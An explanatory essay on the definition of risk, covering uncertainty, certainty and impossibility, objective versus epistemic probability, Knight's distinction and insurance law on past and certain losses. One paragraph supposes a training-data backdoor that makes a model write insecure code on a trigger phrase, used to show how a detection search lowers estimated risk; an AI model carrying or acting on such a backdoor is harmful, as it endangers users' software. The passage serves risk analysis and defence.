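# What makes something a risk: an uncertain future, neither certain nor impossible

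## What is a risk, and what are the three conditions?

Suppose a family lives in a house on low ground beside a river. Next winter the river may or may not flood the ground floor, and the family would be worse off if it did. Most people would say the family runs a risk of flooding. Insurers, engineers, economists and philosophers also use the word "risk" for situations like this one, but they disagree about whether it refers to the flood, the river, the chance of a flood, or the money the family can expect to lose.

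A *state* is an event or a lasting condition of the world that may or may not come about; in this example, the state is water in the ground floor. Clemson University's *Risk*, a page of project guidance, reproduces the Project Management Institute's equally broad definition, which covers any uncertain "event or condition" that would affect a project's objectives. *Harm* is a loss of welfare, such as an injury, a death, or damage to property or the environment.

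A *hazard* is a source of possible harm. The river is a hazard that exists for certain, whatever happens next winter. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) similarly defines hazards as conditions that can lead a system to harm health, life, assets or the environment, and criticizes the way writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably.

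*Exposure* is having something to gain or lose by whether the state comes about. The family are exposed, unlike a stranger who lives far away and owns nothing near the river. Exposure also affects the probability of harm, which *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a study of the European Union's AI law, treats as depending on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a dangerous event happens, and how far anyone can then escape or reduce the damage. The family could move away, the town could build a dyke, or someone could carry the furniture upstairs as the water starts to rise.

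*Probability* is harder to define. The Society for Risk Analysis, in its *SRA Glossary* (2020), describes it in deliberately broad terms as a measure that expresses uncertainty, variation or beliefs and follows the rules of the probability calculus. By that description, a probability of flooding may express how often the river floods or how strongly somebody expects it to.

Either way, the number depends on exactly which state we mean. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk and Uncertainty*, Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019) uses a flooded house as an example. Before asking whether a flood is possible, we have to decide what to hold fixed (such as the laws of nature), what may vary, and how much water counts as flooding. Before asking how probable it is, we have to choose a unit, such as the number of weeks with a flood divided by the total number of weeks. Before asking how bad it is, we need a measure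 of damage, such as the cost of repairs.

The probability of a flood depends on the period considered. If the house has a 1% chance of flooding in any one year, and the years are independent, its chance of flooding at least once in thirty years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for online platforms, where many posts together can do a user considerable harm even if each one does little.

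### The three conditions and their formula

On a common account, a state is a risk when it meets three conditions:

1. It is uncertain whether the state, which would change someone's welfare, will come about.
2. The state is not certain.
3. The state is not impossible.

A formula makes this more exact. Let E be the evidence that someone has at time t, let P(S | E) be the probability of the state S given that evidence, and let W stand for welfare. Then S is a risk, relative to E and t, if

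**S would come about after t, 0 < P(S | E) < 1, and W(with S) ≠ W(without S).**

Because the definition refers to a time, the state must be in the future, so last winter's flood is a loss and no longer a risk. Because the definition also refers to evidence, a hydrologist and the family can assign different probabilities to the same flood without either making a mistake, since they have different evidence.

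The welfare clause excludes states that matter to nobody. It is uncertain whether an odd or an even number of leaves will float past the house next winter, but nobody runs a risk because nobody's welfare depends on it. The sign "≠" also includes changes for the better, which many definitions of risk leave out. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) applies *COVER*, a formal vocabulary of value and risk, to security. Because welfare always belongs to someone, *COVER* treats risk as relative, since one agent may see a threat where another sees an opportunity. For example, the flood that ruins the family's floors brings work to the firm that dries out houses.

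It is less clear which things have welfare. *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology* (2025), an attempt to define risk for use in databases, considers a plant that somebody sets on fire. Burning is bad for the plant, but it is debatable whether plants desire anything or can avert anything. Partly because of such cases, the paper claims only that its conditions are sufficient for a risk, not that they are necessary.

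The three conditions are equivalent to one, uncertainty, if "uncertain" means having a probability strictly between 0 and 1, "certain" means having a probability of 1, and "impossible" means having a probability of 0. An uncertain state is then neither certain nor impossible, because its probability is below 1 and above 0. Conversely, a state that has a probability and is neither certain nor impossible must be uncertain. Listing the other two conditions alongside uncertainty therefore only adds emphasis.

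The two exclusions add something only if "certain" and "impossible" describe the world while "uncertain" describes what somebody knows. Philosophers call a probability that belongs to the world, whatever anyone knows, an *objective chance*, written Ch(S). The stronger account requires both 0 < P(S | E) < 1 and 0 < Ch(S) < 1, and a state can satisfy one without the other.

Suppose a dam upstream burst an hour ago and nothing can stop the water from reaching a family's house, but the family don't know this. On their evidence, the probability of a flood tonight is still small but above 0, so the flood is a risk for them under the formula. But its objective chance is 1, so on the stronger account it is a certain harm they don't know about, rather than a risk.

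In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007, last revised 2022), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives an example in which the harm is impossible. A woman does not know whether a grass snake is poisonous. The species has no poison, so in Hansson's view she is uncertain, but there is no risk that the snake will poison her. In ordinary speech, he writes, uncertainty seems to belong to the person, while risk has a strong objective component, and he compares the two to belief and truth.

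The formula gives the opposite answer for the woman with the snake, because on her evidence the probability of poisoning is above 0. So the formula as it stands and Hansson's verdict can't both be right, unless "risk" has two meanings.

### Hansson's ordinary sense and his five technical senses

"Risk" has more than two meanings in professional use. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from the everyday meaning, in which the word refers, often vaguely, to situations where an undesirable event is "possible but not certain". This excludes both impossible and certain events, and "undesirable" links risk to welfare, though only for changes for the worse. He adds that a risk requires both ignorance and knowledge. Something must be unknown, or there would be no uncertainty, but people must also know something about it before the uncertainty can be a risk for them.

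He then separates five technical senses and illustrates them all with smoking. The right-hand column applies them to the house, with an assumed repair cost of €50,000 after a flood.

| What "risk" means | Smoking | The house by the river |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted event that may or may not occur | Lung cancer | The flood |
| The cause of such an event | Smoking itself, the largest health risk in industrialized countries | The river |
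| The probability of such an event | A chance as high as 50% that smoking shortens a smoker's life | 1% a year |
| The statistical expectation value of such an event: its probability multiplied by its severity | A total greater than that of any other cause that risk analysts have studied | 1% of €50,000, or €500 a year |
| The fact that someone decides under known probabilities | The choice whether to smoke, given good figures for the diseases | The choice whether to buy insurance, given a reliable figure for floods |

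The three conditions define risk in the sense of an unwanted event, except that they also allow for welcome events. Hansson's definitions of risk as a cause, a probability and an expectation value all contain the phrase "may or may not occur", so those senses also depend on an event. Risk in the sense of a decision under known probabilities instead describes the position of the person choosing, and it applies to a bet on a fair coin as well as to a flood.

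Professional risk analysts mostly use "risk" to mean the expectation value, or *expected loss*, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this sense entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear power, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct one. Yet it does not exclude harms that are sure to happen. As the probability of the flood rises to 1, the expected loss rises smoothly to the full €50,000, so a definition of risk needs the words "may or may not occur" to exclude a flood that is certain.

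The same entry reports linguistic evidence that technical definitions have had virtually no effect on how people use the word outside technical settings. Much of the philosophical literature also uses the everyday sense, so that sense is a good starting point for testing the three conditions.

### Who excludes the certain and the impossible

In *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk*, the sociologist Eugene Rosa (1998) tried to base an account of risk on realism, the view that the world is the way it is regardless of what people believe about it. He defined risk as a situation or event in which something of human value, people included, is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. The definition covers welfare ("of human value", "at stake") and uncertainty. It doesn't explicitly exclude certain or impossible outcomes, so readers have to infer both exclusions from the word "uncertain".

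In a later paper, *The logical status of risk* (2010), Rosa reaffirmed that a risk is a state of the world, independent of the people who perceive it. On this realist view, "uncertain" cannot mean merely that someone lacks information. The outcome itself must be open, so its objective chance is neither 0 nor 1. Read this way, Rosa's short definition implies the stronger account, and he would agree with Hansson about the snake.

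One objection to the definition is that it is circular. Dictionaries define "at stake" as "in danger of being lost" or "placed at hazard", and they define danger, hazard and risk in terms of one another. If "at risk" replaces "at stake" in Rosa's definition, a risk becomes a situation in which something of human value is at risk. The objection is especially awkward for Rosa because he had himself appealed to dictionaries when arguing that risk and danger are the same thing.

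But this is mostly a problem of wording. Something is at stake for a person when she has something to gain or lose by the outcome. The clause W(with S) ≠ W(without S) expresses this without using any of the words that the dictionary defines in terms of one another. The objection does show that Rosa cannot rely much on dictionary synonyms.

A textbook, *Risk Management for Individuals and Enterprises*, comes closer to stating all the conditions in one place. Baranoff, Brockett and colleagues define certainty as knowing for sure that something "will or will not happen", which covers both the certain and the impossible. If people knew that something bad was about to occur, they write, they might call the feeling apprehension or dread, but it would not be risk. They define risk as the consequences, good or bad, of an unpredictable situation with at least two possible outcomes. This account includes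 every condition, but because it defines certainty by what people know, ruling out the certain and the impossible adds nothing to the requirement of uncertainty.

Writers on AI have mostly borrowed definitions of risk from older fields. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) follows the usual engineering approach of combining the likelihood of events that AI causes or worsens with the severity of their outcomes. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) uses a definition from the risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn, in which risk is the uncertainty and severity of an activity's consequences for something that humans value.

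The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which concerns the use of machine learning where safety rules are strict, is probably the closest of these texts to the three conditions. It describes a risk as an event that may occur in the future and whose occurrence, consequences or both are uncertain. "May occur" excludes impossible events. But because uncertain consequences are enough, the definition includes an event that is sure to happen, as long as nobody knows what will come of it. The formula can handle such a case by treating the consequence, rather than the event, as the state S, but the paper does not explicitly exclude events that are certain to happen.

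Article 1054 of Colombia's commercial code (Código de Comercio), in the chapter on principles common to land insurance, defines a risk as an uncertain event that does not depend solely on the will of the policyholder, the insured person or the beneficiary, and whose occurrence obliges the insurer to pay. Facts that are certain, except death, and facts that are physically impossible are not risks and cannot be insured. The article also excludes "subjective uncertainty" about whether a particular event has already happened.

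These exclusions have legal consequences because Article 1045 makes an insurable risk one of four essential elements of an insurance contract, together with an insurable interest, a premium and the insurer's conditional obligation. If any of them is missing, the contract has no effect.

The exception for death seems less odd when the period is specified. A person is certain to die at some time, but her death before her policy expires is usually neither certain nor impossible, and a fixed-term policy pays out only if she dies within the term. The requirement about the parties' will has no counterpart in the formula and seems to belong to insurance more than to the idea of risk. An insurer has good reason not to cover a fire that the policyholder can light whenever he likes, but his neighbours would still call that fire a risk.

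The two exclusions in Article 1054 also help show that "uncertain" describes the world rather than the parties' evidence. The drafters wrote "physically" impossible and did not count mere ignorance of what has already happened as uncertainty. If they had meant uncertain on the parties' evidence, they could have simply excluded certain and impossible facts, as the formula does.

Suppose that the owner of the house is abroad and does not know whether the river flooded it last night. On her evidence, the probability of a flood is between 0 and 1, and she has a great deal to lose. Under Article 1054 this is still not a risk, because the flood has either happened or not. The formula also excludes it, but only because it requires the state to come about after t. Without that requirement, a flood last night would count as a risk for her until she learned whether it had happened.

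## Whose uncertainty counts, and must the event lie in the future?

A homeowner who is abroad and doesn't know whether the river flooded her house last night is uncertain about something already settled. Whether she faces a risk depends on what kind of uncertainty the definition requires. If it requires objective chance, she faces none, because a past event has a chance of 1 or 0, and the word "future" adds nothing to the definition. If her own ignorance is enough, the definition needs the word "future" to exclude past events.

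### Risk as a feature of the world

The best argument for Rosa's realism comes from dangers that nobody has noticed. Men who worked with asbestos before anyone suspected it of causing disease were not uncertain about their lungs, yet they ran a serious risk. Doctors discovered that risk later, and people can only discover what is already there. Realism also explains how people can be wrong about a risk. If one engineer puts the chance of a dam failing at one in a million and a colleague puts it at one in a hundred, at least one of them seems to be wrong about the dam.

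*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* follows Aven, Renn and Rosa in taking the realist view that risk exists objectively, though any description of it is "inter-subjective at best". The paper's example is that nobody can perfectly predict how a current AI model will behave, because such models are opaque and non-deterministic, and that this is a fact whoever does the assessing. But only non-determinism is clearly a property of the model. Opacity is a limit on what people can see, and better tools for looking inside the model would reduce it without changing the model. Under the paper's own distinction, opacity is therefore a source of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what someone does not know, rather than *aleatory* uncertainty, the randomness that no amount of learning removes.

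Determinism is the view that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. If it is true, every event, including next winter's flood, already has an objective chance of 0 or 1, so there is no aleatory uncertainty. The stronger account, on which a risk needs 0 < Ch(S) < 1, would then imply that nobody has ever run a risk, even by playing Russian roulette.

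Realists can appeal to physics, since on many interpretations of quantum mechanics, when a radioactive atom decays really is a matter of chance. But other interpretations are deterministic and fit the same experiments, and it would be odd if the family by the river couldn't know whether they run a risk of flooding until physicists settled the question.

A more promising reply is to treat chance as a frequency, which is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes risk scientists to mean by "objective risk". A river that floods in one winter out of a hundred has that frequency even if each winter's weather followed inevitably from the state of the atmosphere the summer before. But somebody has to choose which winters to count. The frequency might be 1 in 100 among all winters and 1 in 20 among winters after a wet autumn. Among winters that match the coming one in every detail, it would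 be 0 or 1 if determinism is true. Nothing about the river makes one of these classes the right one. People mostly choose by what they are able to find out, so the realist who defends chance this way still makes it depend partly on knowledge.

### Risk as a feature of what someone knows

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti denied that objective probabilities exist. In *Theory of Probability* (1974), he defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays one unit of money if the event happens.

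She has to set prices that obey the rules of probability, or she can be exposed to a sure loss. If she would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth €1 if the house floods, and 60 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it doesn't, anyone who sells her both tickets takes €1.20 and pays out €1 whether or not the house floods. To avoid such sure losses, her two prices must add up to €1.

De Finetti wrote that it doesn't matter whether an event is already determined or whether other people know the outcome, because only the person's own knowledge and ignorance count. His view is therefore compatible with determinism. If the dam upstream has burst and the family doesn't know, they can reasonably price the first ticket at a few cents, while the dam keeper, who does know, would pay almost a full euro.

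Glyn Holton, who writes on financial risk, extended this approach from probability to risk. In *Defining Risk* (2004) he defines risk as "exposure to a proposition of which one is uncertain", where being uncertain means not knowing whether the proposition is true. Someone who knew everything would therefore run no risks.

Holton says people can be uncertain without perceiving it, so he can accept that the asbestos workers ran a risk even though they weren't worried. He gives the example of someone who mistakes a ten-sided die for an ordinary six-sided one. Suppose she has bet her savings against a seven. She feels no uncertainty because she thinks a seven is impossible. But a seven may come up, so she doesn't know that it won't. She is therefore uncertain in Holton's sense, and she is exposed because she has bet her savings.

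This allows an unnoticed danger to count as a risk, though it somewhat weakens the claim that risk exists only in the mind. Her uncertainty comes from the number of sides on the die, about which she is mistaken. The formula from the previous section can still be applied if we separate her evidence from her confidence. If she only glanced at the die, her evidence may leave, say, a 5% probability that it has ten sides. The probability of a seven on that evidence is 5% of one in ten, or 0.5%, even though she would have put it at zero.

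Hansson's grass snake example tests the view with the opposite case, in which a person perceives a danger that doesn't exist. Once the woman learns that the species has no poison, she will probably say that there was never any risk. Her new evidence can't be the whole explanation, though a follower of de Finetti might appeal to it. She also has new evidence when the ten-sided die lands on a two, but she won't say that there was never any risk of a seven. People take back the word "risk" when they learn what kind of thing they were dealing with, but usually not when they learn only how things turned out. This gives some support to Hansson's claim that risk has a strong objective component. It doesn't establish objective chance in the strict sense, since on a determinist's view the roll of the die was as fixed as the chemistry of the snake.

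Much of this dispute goes away if speakers say whose evidence they mean. The snake is a risk on the woman's evidence but not on a zoologist's. The asbestos workers ran a risk given what doctors later found out, even though the workers themselves were unworried. For decisions, not knowing whether harm will follow has to be enough to make something a risk, because people can only act on the evidence they have or can get in time. The objective reading is more useful afterwards, for judging how good that evidence was.

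### Knight's urn

Some economists would object to calling something a "risk" when nobody can put a number on its probability. The objection goes back to the American economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and used "uncertainty" for the rest. Knight wanted to explain profit. He thought it was the reward for bearing unmeasurable losses, since a business can insure against measurable ones or budget for them like any other cost.

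He imagines two men drawing from an urn. The first knows only that it contains red and black balls, while the second knows that there are three red balls for every black one. If each man loses €100 by drawing black, the second can calculate that his probability of losing is 1/4 and his expected loss is €25. The first can't calculate either figure. If he had to bet, he would probably treat the colours as equally likely, but he has no good reason to believe that they are.

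Yet both men may lose €100, and the loss is neither certain nor impossible for either of them, so all three conditions hold. Knight's distinction concerns how much someone knows about a probability. Whether the loss is a risk is a separate question that comes first.

Decision theorists have kept a version of Knight's vocabulary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they speak of a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly available. For example, a forecaster may be able to say only that the probability of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4. If rain would cost a farmer €100, his expected loss is between €10 and €40. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, an evaluator similarly puts the chance that an AI model gives inaccurate information at 25% to 50%.

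If something were a risk only when its probability was exactly known, there would be very few risks. Hansson points out in the encyclopedia that the clear cases are idealized dice and coins that everyone takes to be fair. Engineers have good failure statistics for components with a long record of use, but only experts' estimates for new types. On Knight's usage, a new component would carry no risk until the statistics came in, yet anyone deciding whether to fly with it needs to count its possible failure as a risk before then.

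### The ship that may already have sunk

Many definitions of risk contain the word "future". The Risk and Insurance Management Society, for example, refers to "uncertain future outcome(s)" that can improve or worsen someone's position. De Finetti saw no need for this restriction to the future, because he thought people can be uncertain in the same way about an unforeseeable future and about a past that nobody noticed or that they have forgotten.

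Marine insurers have long worked on the same assumption. When news travelled no faster than ships, neither a merchant in London nor his insurer could know whether a vessel on the other side of the world was still afloat. The standard Lloyd's policy, which the Irish Statute Book's *Marine Insurance Act, 1906* reprints in a schedule, therefore insures the ship and goods "lost or not lost". Under the first rule for interpreting that policy in the UK's *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, "the risk attaches" even if the loss occurred before the parties made the contract, unless the insured then knew of the loss and the insurer did not.

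Suppose a ship carrying £10,000 of cargo is overdue, and the merchant and the insurer both think there is a 10% chance that it has already sunk. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is £1,000. The premium would be the same if the voyage started tomorrow and had a 10% chance of ending in a sinking. The overdue ship's objective chance of having sunk is either 0 or 1, but that doesn't affect the price because neither party knows which.

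Under section 6 of the *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, a person must normally have an interest in the insured property at the time of the loss. With "lost or not lost" cover, he may recover his money even if he acquired the interest afterwards, subject to the same exception for what he knew. So a merchant who insures cargo in this way on Tuesday and buys it on Wednesday can claim for a sinking on Monday, provided that neither he nor the insurer had heard of it. But under section 6(2), a person who had no interest at the time of the loss can't acquire one by any act or choice after he becomes aware of the loss.

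All of these rules depend on what people knew and when they knew it, which fits the view that uncertainty belongs to people. But the phrase "the risk attaches" is insurers' language for the start of cover, so it is weak evidence of how anyone else uses the word "risk".

California applies the principle far beyond ships. Section 250 of its Insurance Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Insurance Code* (2025), lets people insure against "any contingent or unknown event, whether past or future" that could harm someone with an insurable interest or make them liable, subject to the rest of the code. Section 22, reproduced in Justia's *CA Ins Code § 22* (2016), also uses the words "contingent or unknown" in its definition of insurance. A contingent event may or may not happen, while an unknown event may have happened already. By joining the two words with "or", California's legislators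 accepted both the objective and the epistemic reading as grounds for insurance.

### Did Colombia relax its rule?

Article 1054 of Colombia's *Código de Comercio*, by contrast, does not treat mere ignorance of whether something has already happened as a risk. Colombian lawyers call the excluded case *riesgo putativo*, or putative risk. *Análisis técnico* (Uribe Lozada, 2016), a study of Colombian liability insurance, quotes the lawyer Bernardo Botero Morales, who notes that Article 1706 of the same code nevertheless permits putative risks in marine insurance. Botero calls that article archaic because communications are now so fast. In 1993, Article 23 of Law 35 also allowed insurers of financial businesses to cover past facts that neither the policyholder nor the insurer knew about.

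Law 389 of 1997 added more exceptions. Article 4 allows two types of insurance to cover events from before the policy began (Función Pública, *Ley 389 de 1997*, 1997). Fidelity insurance, which protects employers against dishonest staff, and insurance of financial risks may cover losses that the insured discovers during the policy period. Liability insurance may cover claims that victims make during that period, which is known as *claims-made* cover. The government may extend the article to other lines of insurance.

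Begué Hoyos and Valencia Cardona (2021) explain that Article 4 was meant to align Colombian law with the international market and to deal with "long-tail" claims, which arrive many years after the event. According to Uribe Lozada, insurers had sometimes had to pay ten or twenty years after a policy expired, and they suffered heavy losses in the 1980s when asbestosis and the effects of thalidomide and other products came to light. Insurers wanted claims-made cover because it lets them close their books once the agreed period is over.

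Whether this contradicts Article 1054 depends on which event the policy insures. Uribe Lozada argues that cover now depends on the discovery or the claim, which comes after the damage. When the policy begins, that event has not happened and may never happen, so on his account the insurer is covering an uncertain future event.

This is convincing for liability insurance. A surgeon who injured a patient last year will pay nothing if the patient never complains, so a claim would make him worse off. The Spanish jurist Joaquín Garrigues, whom Uribe Lozada quotes, even said that the true loss doesn't occur until the victim seeks compensation. But Colombia's Supreme Court held in 2005 that the loss is the creation of the debt, which on the usual view happens when the surgeon injures the patient. Even on that view, it remains uncertain whether anyone will ever collect.

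The explanation works less well for discovery. If an employee stole €200,000 from a bank last year, the bank has been €200,000 poorer ever since, and discovering the theft doesn't add to the loss. The bank has insured against a past loss that it didn't know about. So Law 389 relaxed the Colombian rule in substance, at least for fidelity and financial-risk insurance, but left the text of Article 1054 unchanged. The exception doesn't cover an ordinary policy on a house that may have flooded last night, unless the government has extended it.

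The laws therefore don't settle whether a past event can be a risk. Legislators choose which contracts courts should enforce, and they may disallow insurance for past losses simply because it is hard to prove what a policyholder secretly knew. But the British and Californian rules do show that people can price and trade uncertainty about the past as they do uncertainty about the future, without confusion.

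### Hidden facts, with the harm still to come

Defenders of the word "future" have a better reply to cases in which the hidden fact is settled but the harm is not. Suppose a woman may have an undetected tumour. Whether she has it is already settled, and people say that she is "at risk of having cancer", but the tumour matters because of what it may do to her later. If the state S is her death from the cancer within five years, it meets the formula's time condition.

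Some invented figures show how the two facts fit together. Suppose that, on her present evidence, she has a 2% probability of having the tumour, and that 40% of people with such a tumour die of it within five years if untreated. Without treatment, her probability of dying of it in that time is 2% of 40%, or 0.8%. A scan that finds the tumour would raise this to 40%, and one that reliably rules it out would lower it to about zero. Finding the tumour does her no harm, and it benefits her if treatment then cuts the probability from 40% to 15%.

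But the 0.8% figure is awkward for a realist. If chance depends on whether the tumour is there, then her chance of dying from it untreated is already either 40% or zero, never 0.8%. Yet she and her doctor need the 0.8% figure to decide whether a scan is worth having. So the reply keeps the harm in the future, as the definition requires, but it gives the right probability only on the epistemic reading.

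An inherited disease that always kills, but only in middle age, is an even clearer example. A young man who doesn't know whether he carries the gene is already either certain to die of the disease or certain not to. His death from it is a risk given his evidence, but not on any account of objective chance.

Engineers treat hidden defects the same way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson considers an aeroplane engine that may have a serious defect. It is better to delay the flight and find that the engine was fine than to take off with one that fails. The engine either already has the defect or doesn't, but the crash would be in the future.

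Now take an AI model that a developer has finished training. Someone may have planted text in the training data so that the model writes insecure computer code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% probability that the model has this defect, and a 20% probability that, if it does, somebody will exploit it within a year. The probability of harm is then 1%. The developer searches for the defect with a method that finds four out of five such defects and never raises a false alarm, and the search finds nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability of a defect falls to

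**(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1.04%,**

and the probability of harm falls to about 0.2%. The model is exactly the same as it was before the search. The risk on the developer's evidence has fallen by almost four-fifths because the developer has learned something.

The reply fails when the harm is already complete. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* looks at software that screens job applications, and uses a common legal test that counts a result as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Suppose an employer has used such a tool for a year and nobody has checked its results, which were that it selected 30% of the men and 21% of the women, a ratio of 70%. The women it wrongly turned away have already lost those jobs, so for them this is a loss they don't know about rather than a risk. The employer is at risk because these women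 may sue, and next year's applicants are at risk if the employer keeps using the tool.

It is tempting to rescue the future condition even here, by pointing out that any loss has later effects. The merchant whose ship sank on Monday will get the bad news on Friday, and will have less to spend for years. But if we count the cargo as lost on Monday, we can't count it again on Friday. Only further harm should qualify, such as a bankruptcy that he could have avoided had he known sooner. (Someone who thinks that people are worse off only when they experience the difference could date the whole harm to Friday, but on that view the thief who is never caught has done the bank's owners no harm at all.)

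The condition that the event lie in the future holds for tumours, engines and AI models if we apply it to the harm rather than to the fact that causes it. The word "risk" does not itself require this, because an insurer can properly speak of the risk that a ship has already sunk. Keeping the condition is a choice, and a reasonable one, because someone who learns of a future harm may still be able to prevent it, whereas the merchant can only find out what happened to his cargo and perhaps collect insurance.

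## Why is a certain harm not a risk?

A man leaps from an aeroplane without a parachute. If he is certain to die, Holton argues, he faces no risk.

The conclusion follows from Holton's definition of risk as exposure to a proposition of which one is uncertain. The man is exposed to the proposition that he will die when he hits the ground, since he has his life to lose, but he isn't uncertain about it, so he faces no risk. The formula 0 < P(S | E) < 1 gives the same result, because the probability of his death is 1.

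Many people will find it odd that a certain harm is not a risk. A skydiver with a sound parachute runs a small risk, and one with a torn parachute runs a large risk. A skydiver with no parachute is in far more danger than either, yet on this view he runs no risk because his death is certain.

Holton can agree that the man is in danger while denying that he faces a risk, because "danger" covers harms that are sure to come as well as harms that may come. Ordinary speech gives this distinction some support. When a patient has only hours to live, her doctors say that she is dying. Telling her family that she is "at risk of dying" would mislead them, because the phrase suggests that she may survive.

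But a misleading statement can still be true. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that "some of the students passed" suggests that others failed, although it remains true if they all passed. Perhaps "there is a risk that she will die" similarly suggests that she may live, but would still be true if her death were certain. In that case a certain harm is still a risk, and the doctors avoid the word only because they can say something more informative. Ordinary speech doesn't clearly favour either explanation, so the argument for excluding certain harms has to rest mainly on the exclusion's usefulness.

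The parachute example also depends on how strictly we take "certain". The safety engineer Matthew Squair used it on a mailing list, and Tockey (2017), in *Confusion over Risk, Yet Again*, agreed with him that a harm with a probability of 1 is not a risk. Squair asked readers not to quibble about trees and to imagine the fall over the Nullarbor, an almost treeless plain in Australia. A fall into trees is not certain to kill. In 1944 the British airman Nicholas Alkemade jumped without a parachute from a burning bomber at about 5,500 metres and survived because pine branches and snow broke his fall.

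A real jumper's probability of dying is therefore slightly below 1, so on a strict reading he does face a risk. If "certain" required a probability of exactly 1, hardly any future harm would qualify, and excluding certain harms from risk would make almost no difference. In practice, people call a harm certain when the chance of escaping it is too small to affect what they do. How small that is depends on the decision, and courts disagree about it, as the insurance cases below show.

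### Expected loss and standard deviation

Whether the exclusion seems natural also depends on how we measure risk. Risk analysts mostly use expected loss, but investors often use the *standard deviation*, which measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average.

Suppose that someone will lose €100 with probability p and otherwise lose nothing. Her expected loss is 100p. To find the standard deviation, we take each outcome's distance from this average, square it, weight the squares by their probabilities, add them up, and take the square root. If p is 0.01, the expected loss is €1. She has a 99% chance of losing nothing, which is €1 away from the average, and a 1% chance of losing €100, which is €99 away. The standard deviation is

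**√(0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 99²) = √99 ≈ €9.95.**

For any p, the same steps give 100√(p(1 − p)).

| Probability of losing €100 | Expected loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | €1 | €9.95 |
| 0.5 | €50 | €50 |
| 0.99 | €99 | €9.95 |
| 1 | €100 | €0 |

If we define risk as standard deviation, we don't need a special rule to exclude harms that are certain, because the standard deviation falls smoothly to zero as the loss becomes certain. If we define risk as expected loss, we do need the rule, and it creates a sudden drop. For a possible loss of €100, the risk is €99.99 at a probability of 0.9999 and zero at a probability of 1, even though the expected loss has risen by one cent.

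The standard deviation has strange consequences as a measure of risk. It gives a 1% chance of losing €100 and a 99% chance of losing it the same score, although almost anyone would much rather have the first. Above 50%, making the loss more likely lowers the score. By this measure, a vandal who weakened a dyke and raised the probability of a flood from 50% to 99% would cut a homeowner's risk by about four-fifths.

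An article in Financial Advisor criticizes professionals for building portfolios on the standard deviation, which measures only volatility. It quotes Holton, who thinks nobody can define exposure or uncertainty operationally, meaning by a procedure for measuring them. His verdict on the parachutist therefore doesn't depend on the standard deviation, although using the standard deviation would lead to the same verdict.

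Expected loss doesn't show whether a loss is certain or uncertain. A sure loss of €1 and a 1% chance of losing €100 both have an expected loss of €1. Yet many families facing a 1% chance of losing €50,000 will pay somewhat more than the expected loss of €500 to avoid it. Squair also calls it a fallacy to equate risk with expectation, but his reason is that irreversible losses differ from reversible ones.

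A harm stops being a risk when its probability reaches 1, but this matters less if we judge the harm's importance separately. We can call a harm a risk only if it is uncertain, and still use expected loss, among other things, to decide how much to spend on preventing it. A family that would pay €9,900 to remove a 99% chance of losing €10,000 should pay about €10,000 to avoid losing it for certain. Excluding harms that are certain causes problems when people assume that these harms matter less because they aren't called risks.

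### Why insurers refuse certain losses

Insurers exclude losses that are certain to happen because nobody gains from insuring them. The house by the river has a 1% yearly chance of a €50,000 repair bill, so an insurer might charge €650 a year, which is the expected loss of €500 plus €150 for its costs and profit. The family may gladly pay the extra €150 to avoid a bill it can't afford. If the flood were certain, the premium would be €50,000 plus the insurer's costs, and the family would get only €50,000 back.

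Courts apply a rule with much the same effect. Insurance covers only *fortuitous* losses, meaning those that happen by chance. *Fortuity* (Cozen and Bennett, 1985) describes this rule as an unnamed exclusion in every "all risk" policy, which covers any cause of loss it doesn't expressly exclude.

The leading insurance case is *British & Foreign Marine Insurance v. Gaunt*, from 1921. Small steamers had carried bales of Patagonian wool on their open decks, and fresh water had soaked the wool before it was loaded for England. The House of Lords made the insurer pay. But Lord Sumner added that an all-risk policy covers "a risk, not a certainty", and so excludes ordinary wear and tear.

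Five years later an American judge, Augustus Hand, applied this to two boilers on the same steamship. One had burst during a pressure test, and he ruled that the policy covered it. The other had passed its test but had developed cracks by the time workers stripped it some months later. Hand couldn't tell whether the cracks came from wear, a hidden defect or inevitable decay. Because he couldn't say they were fortuitous, he refused cover for that boiler.

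According to Law Journal Newsletters (2008), such defects are excluded because property already doomed by its own qualities presents no risk to insure. This reasoning treats certainty as a fact about the property, but Cozen and Bennett found that later courts had increasingly asked what the owner knew instead. Their examples are a house bound to crack because of the soil beneath it and an ore-processing plant bound to collapse because of design errors. Under the newer rule, both losses count as fortuitous if the owners didn't know they were coming, even if a competent engineer would have seen the problem.

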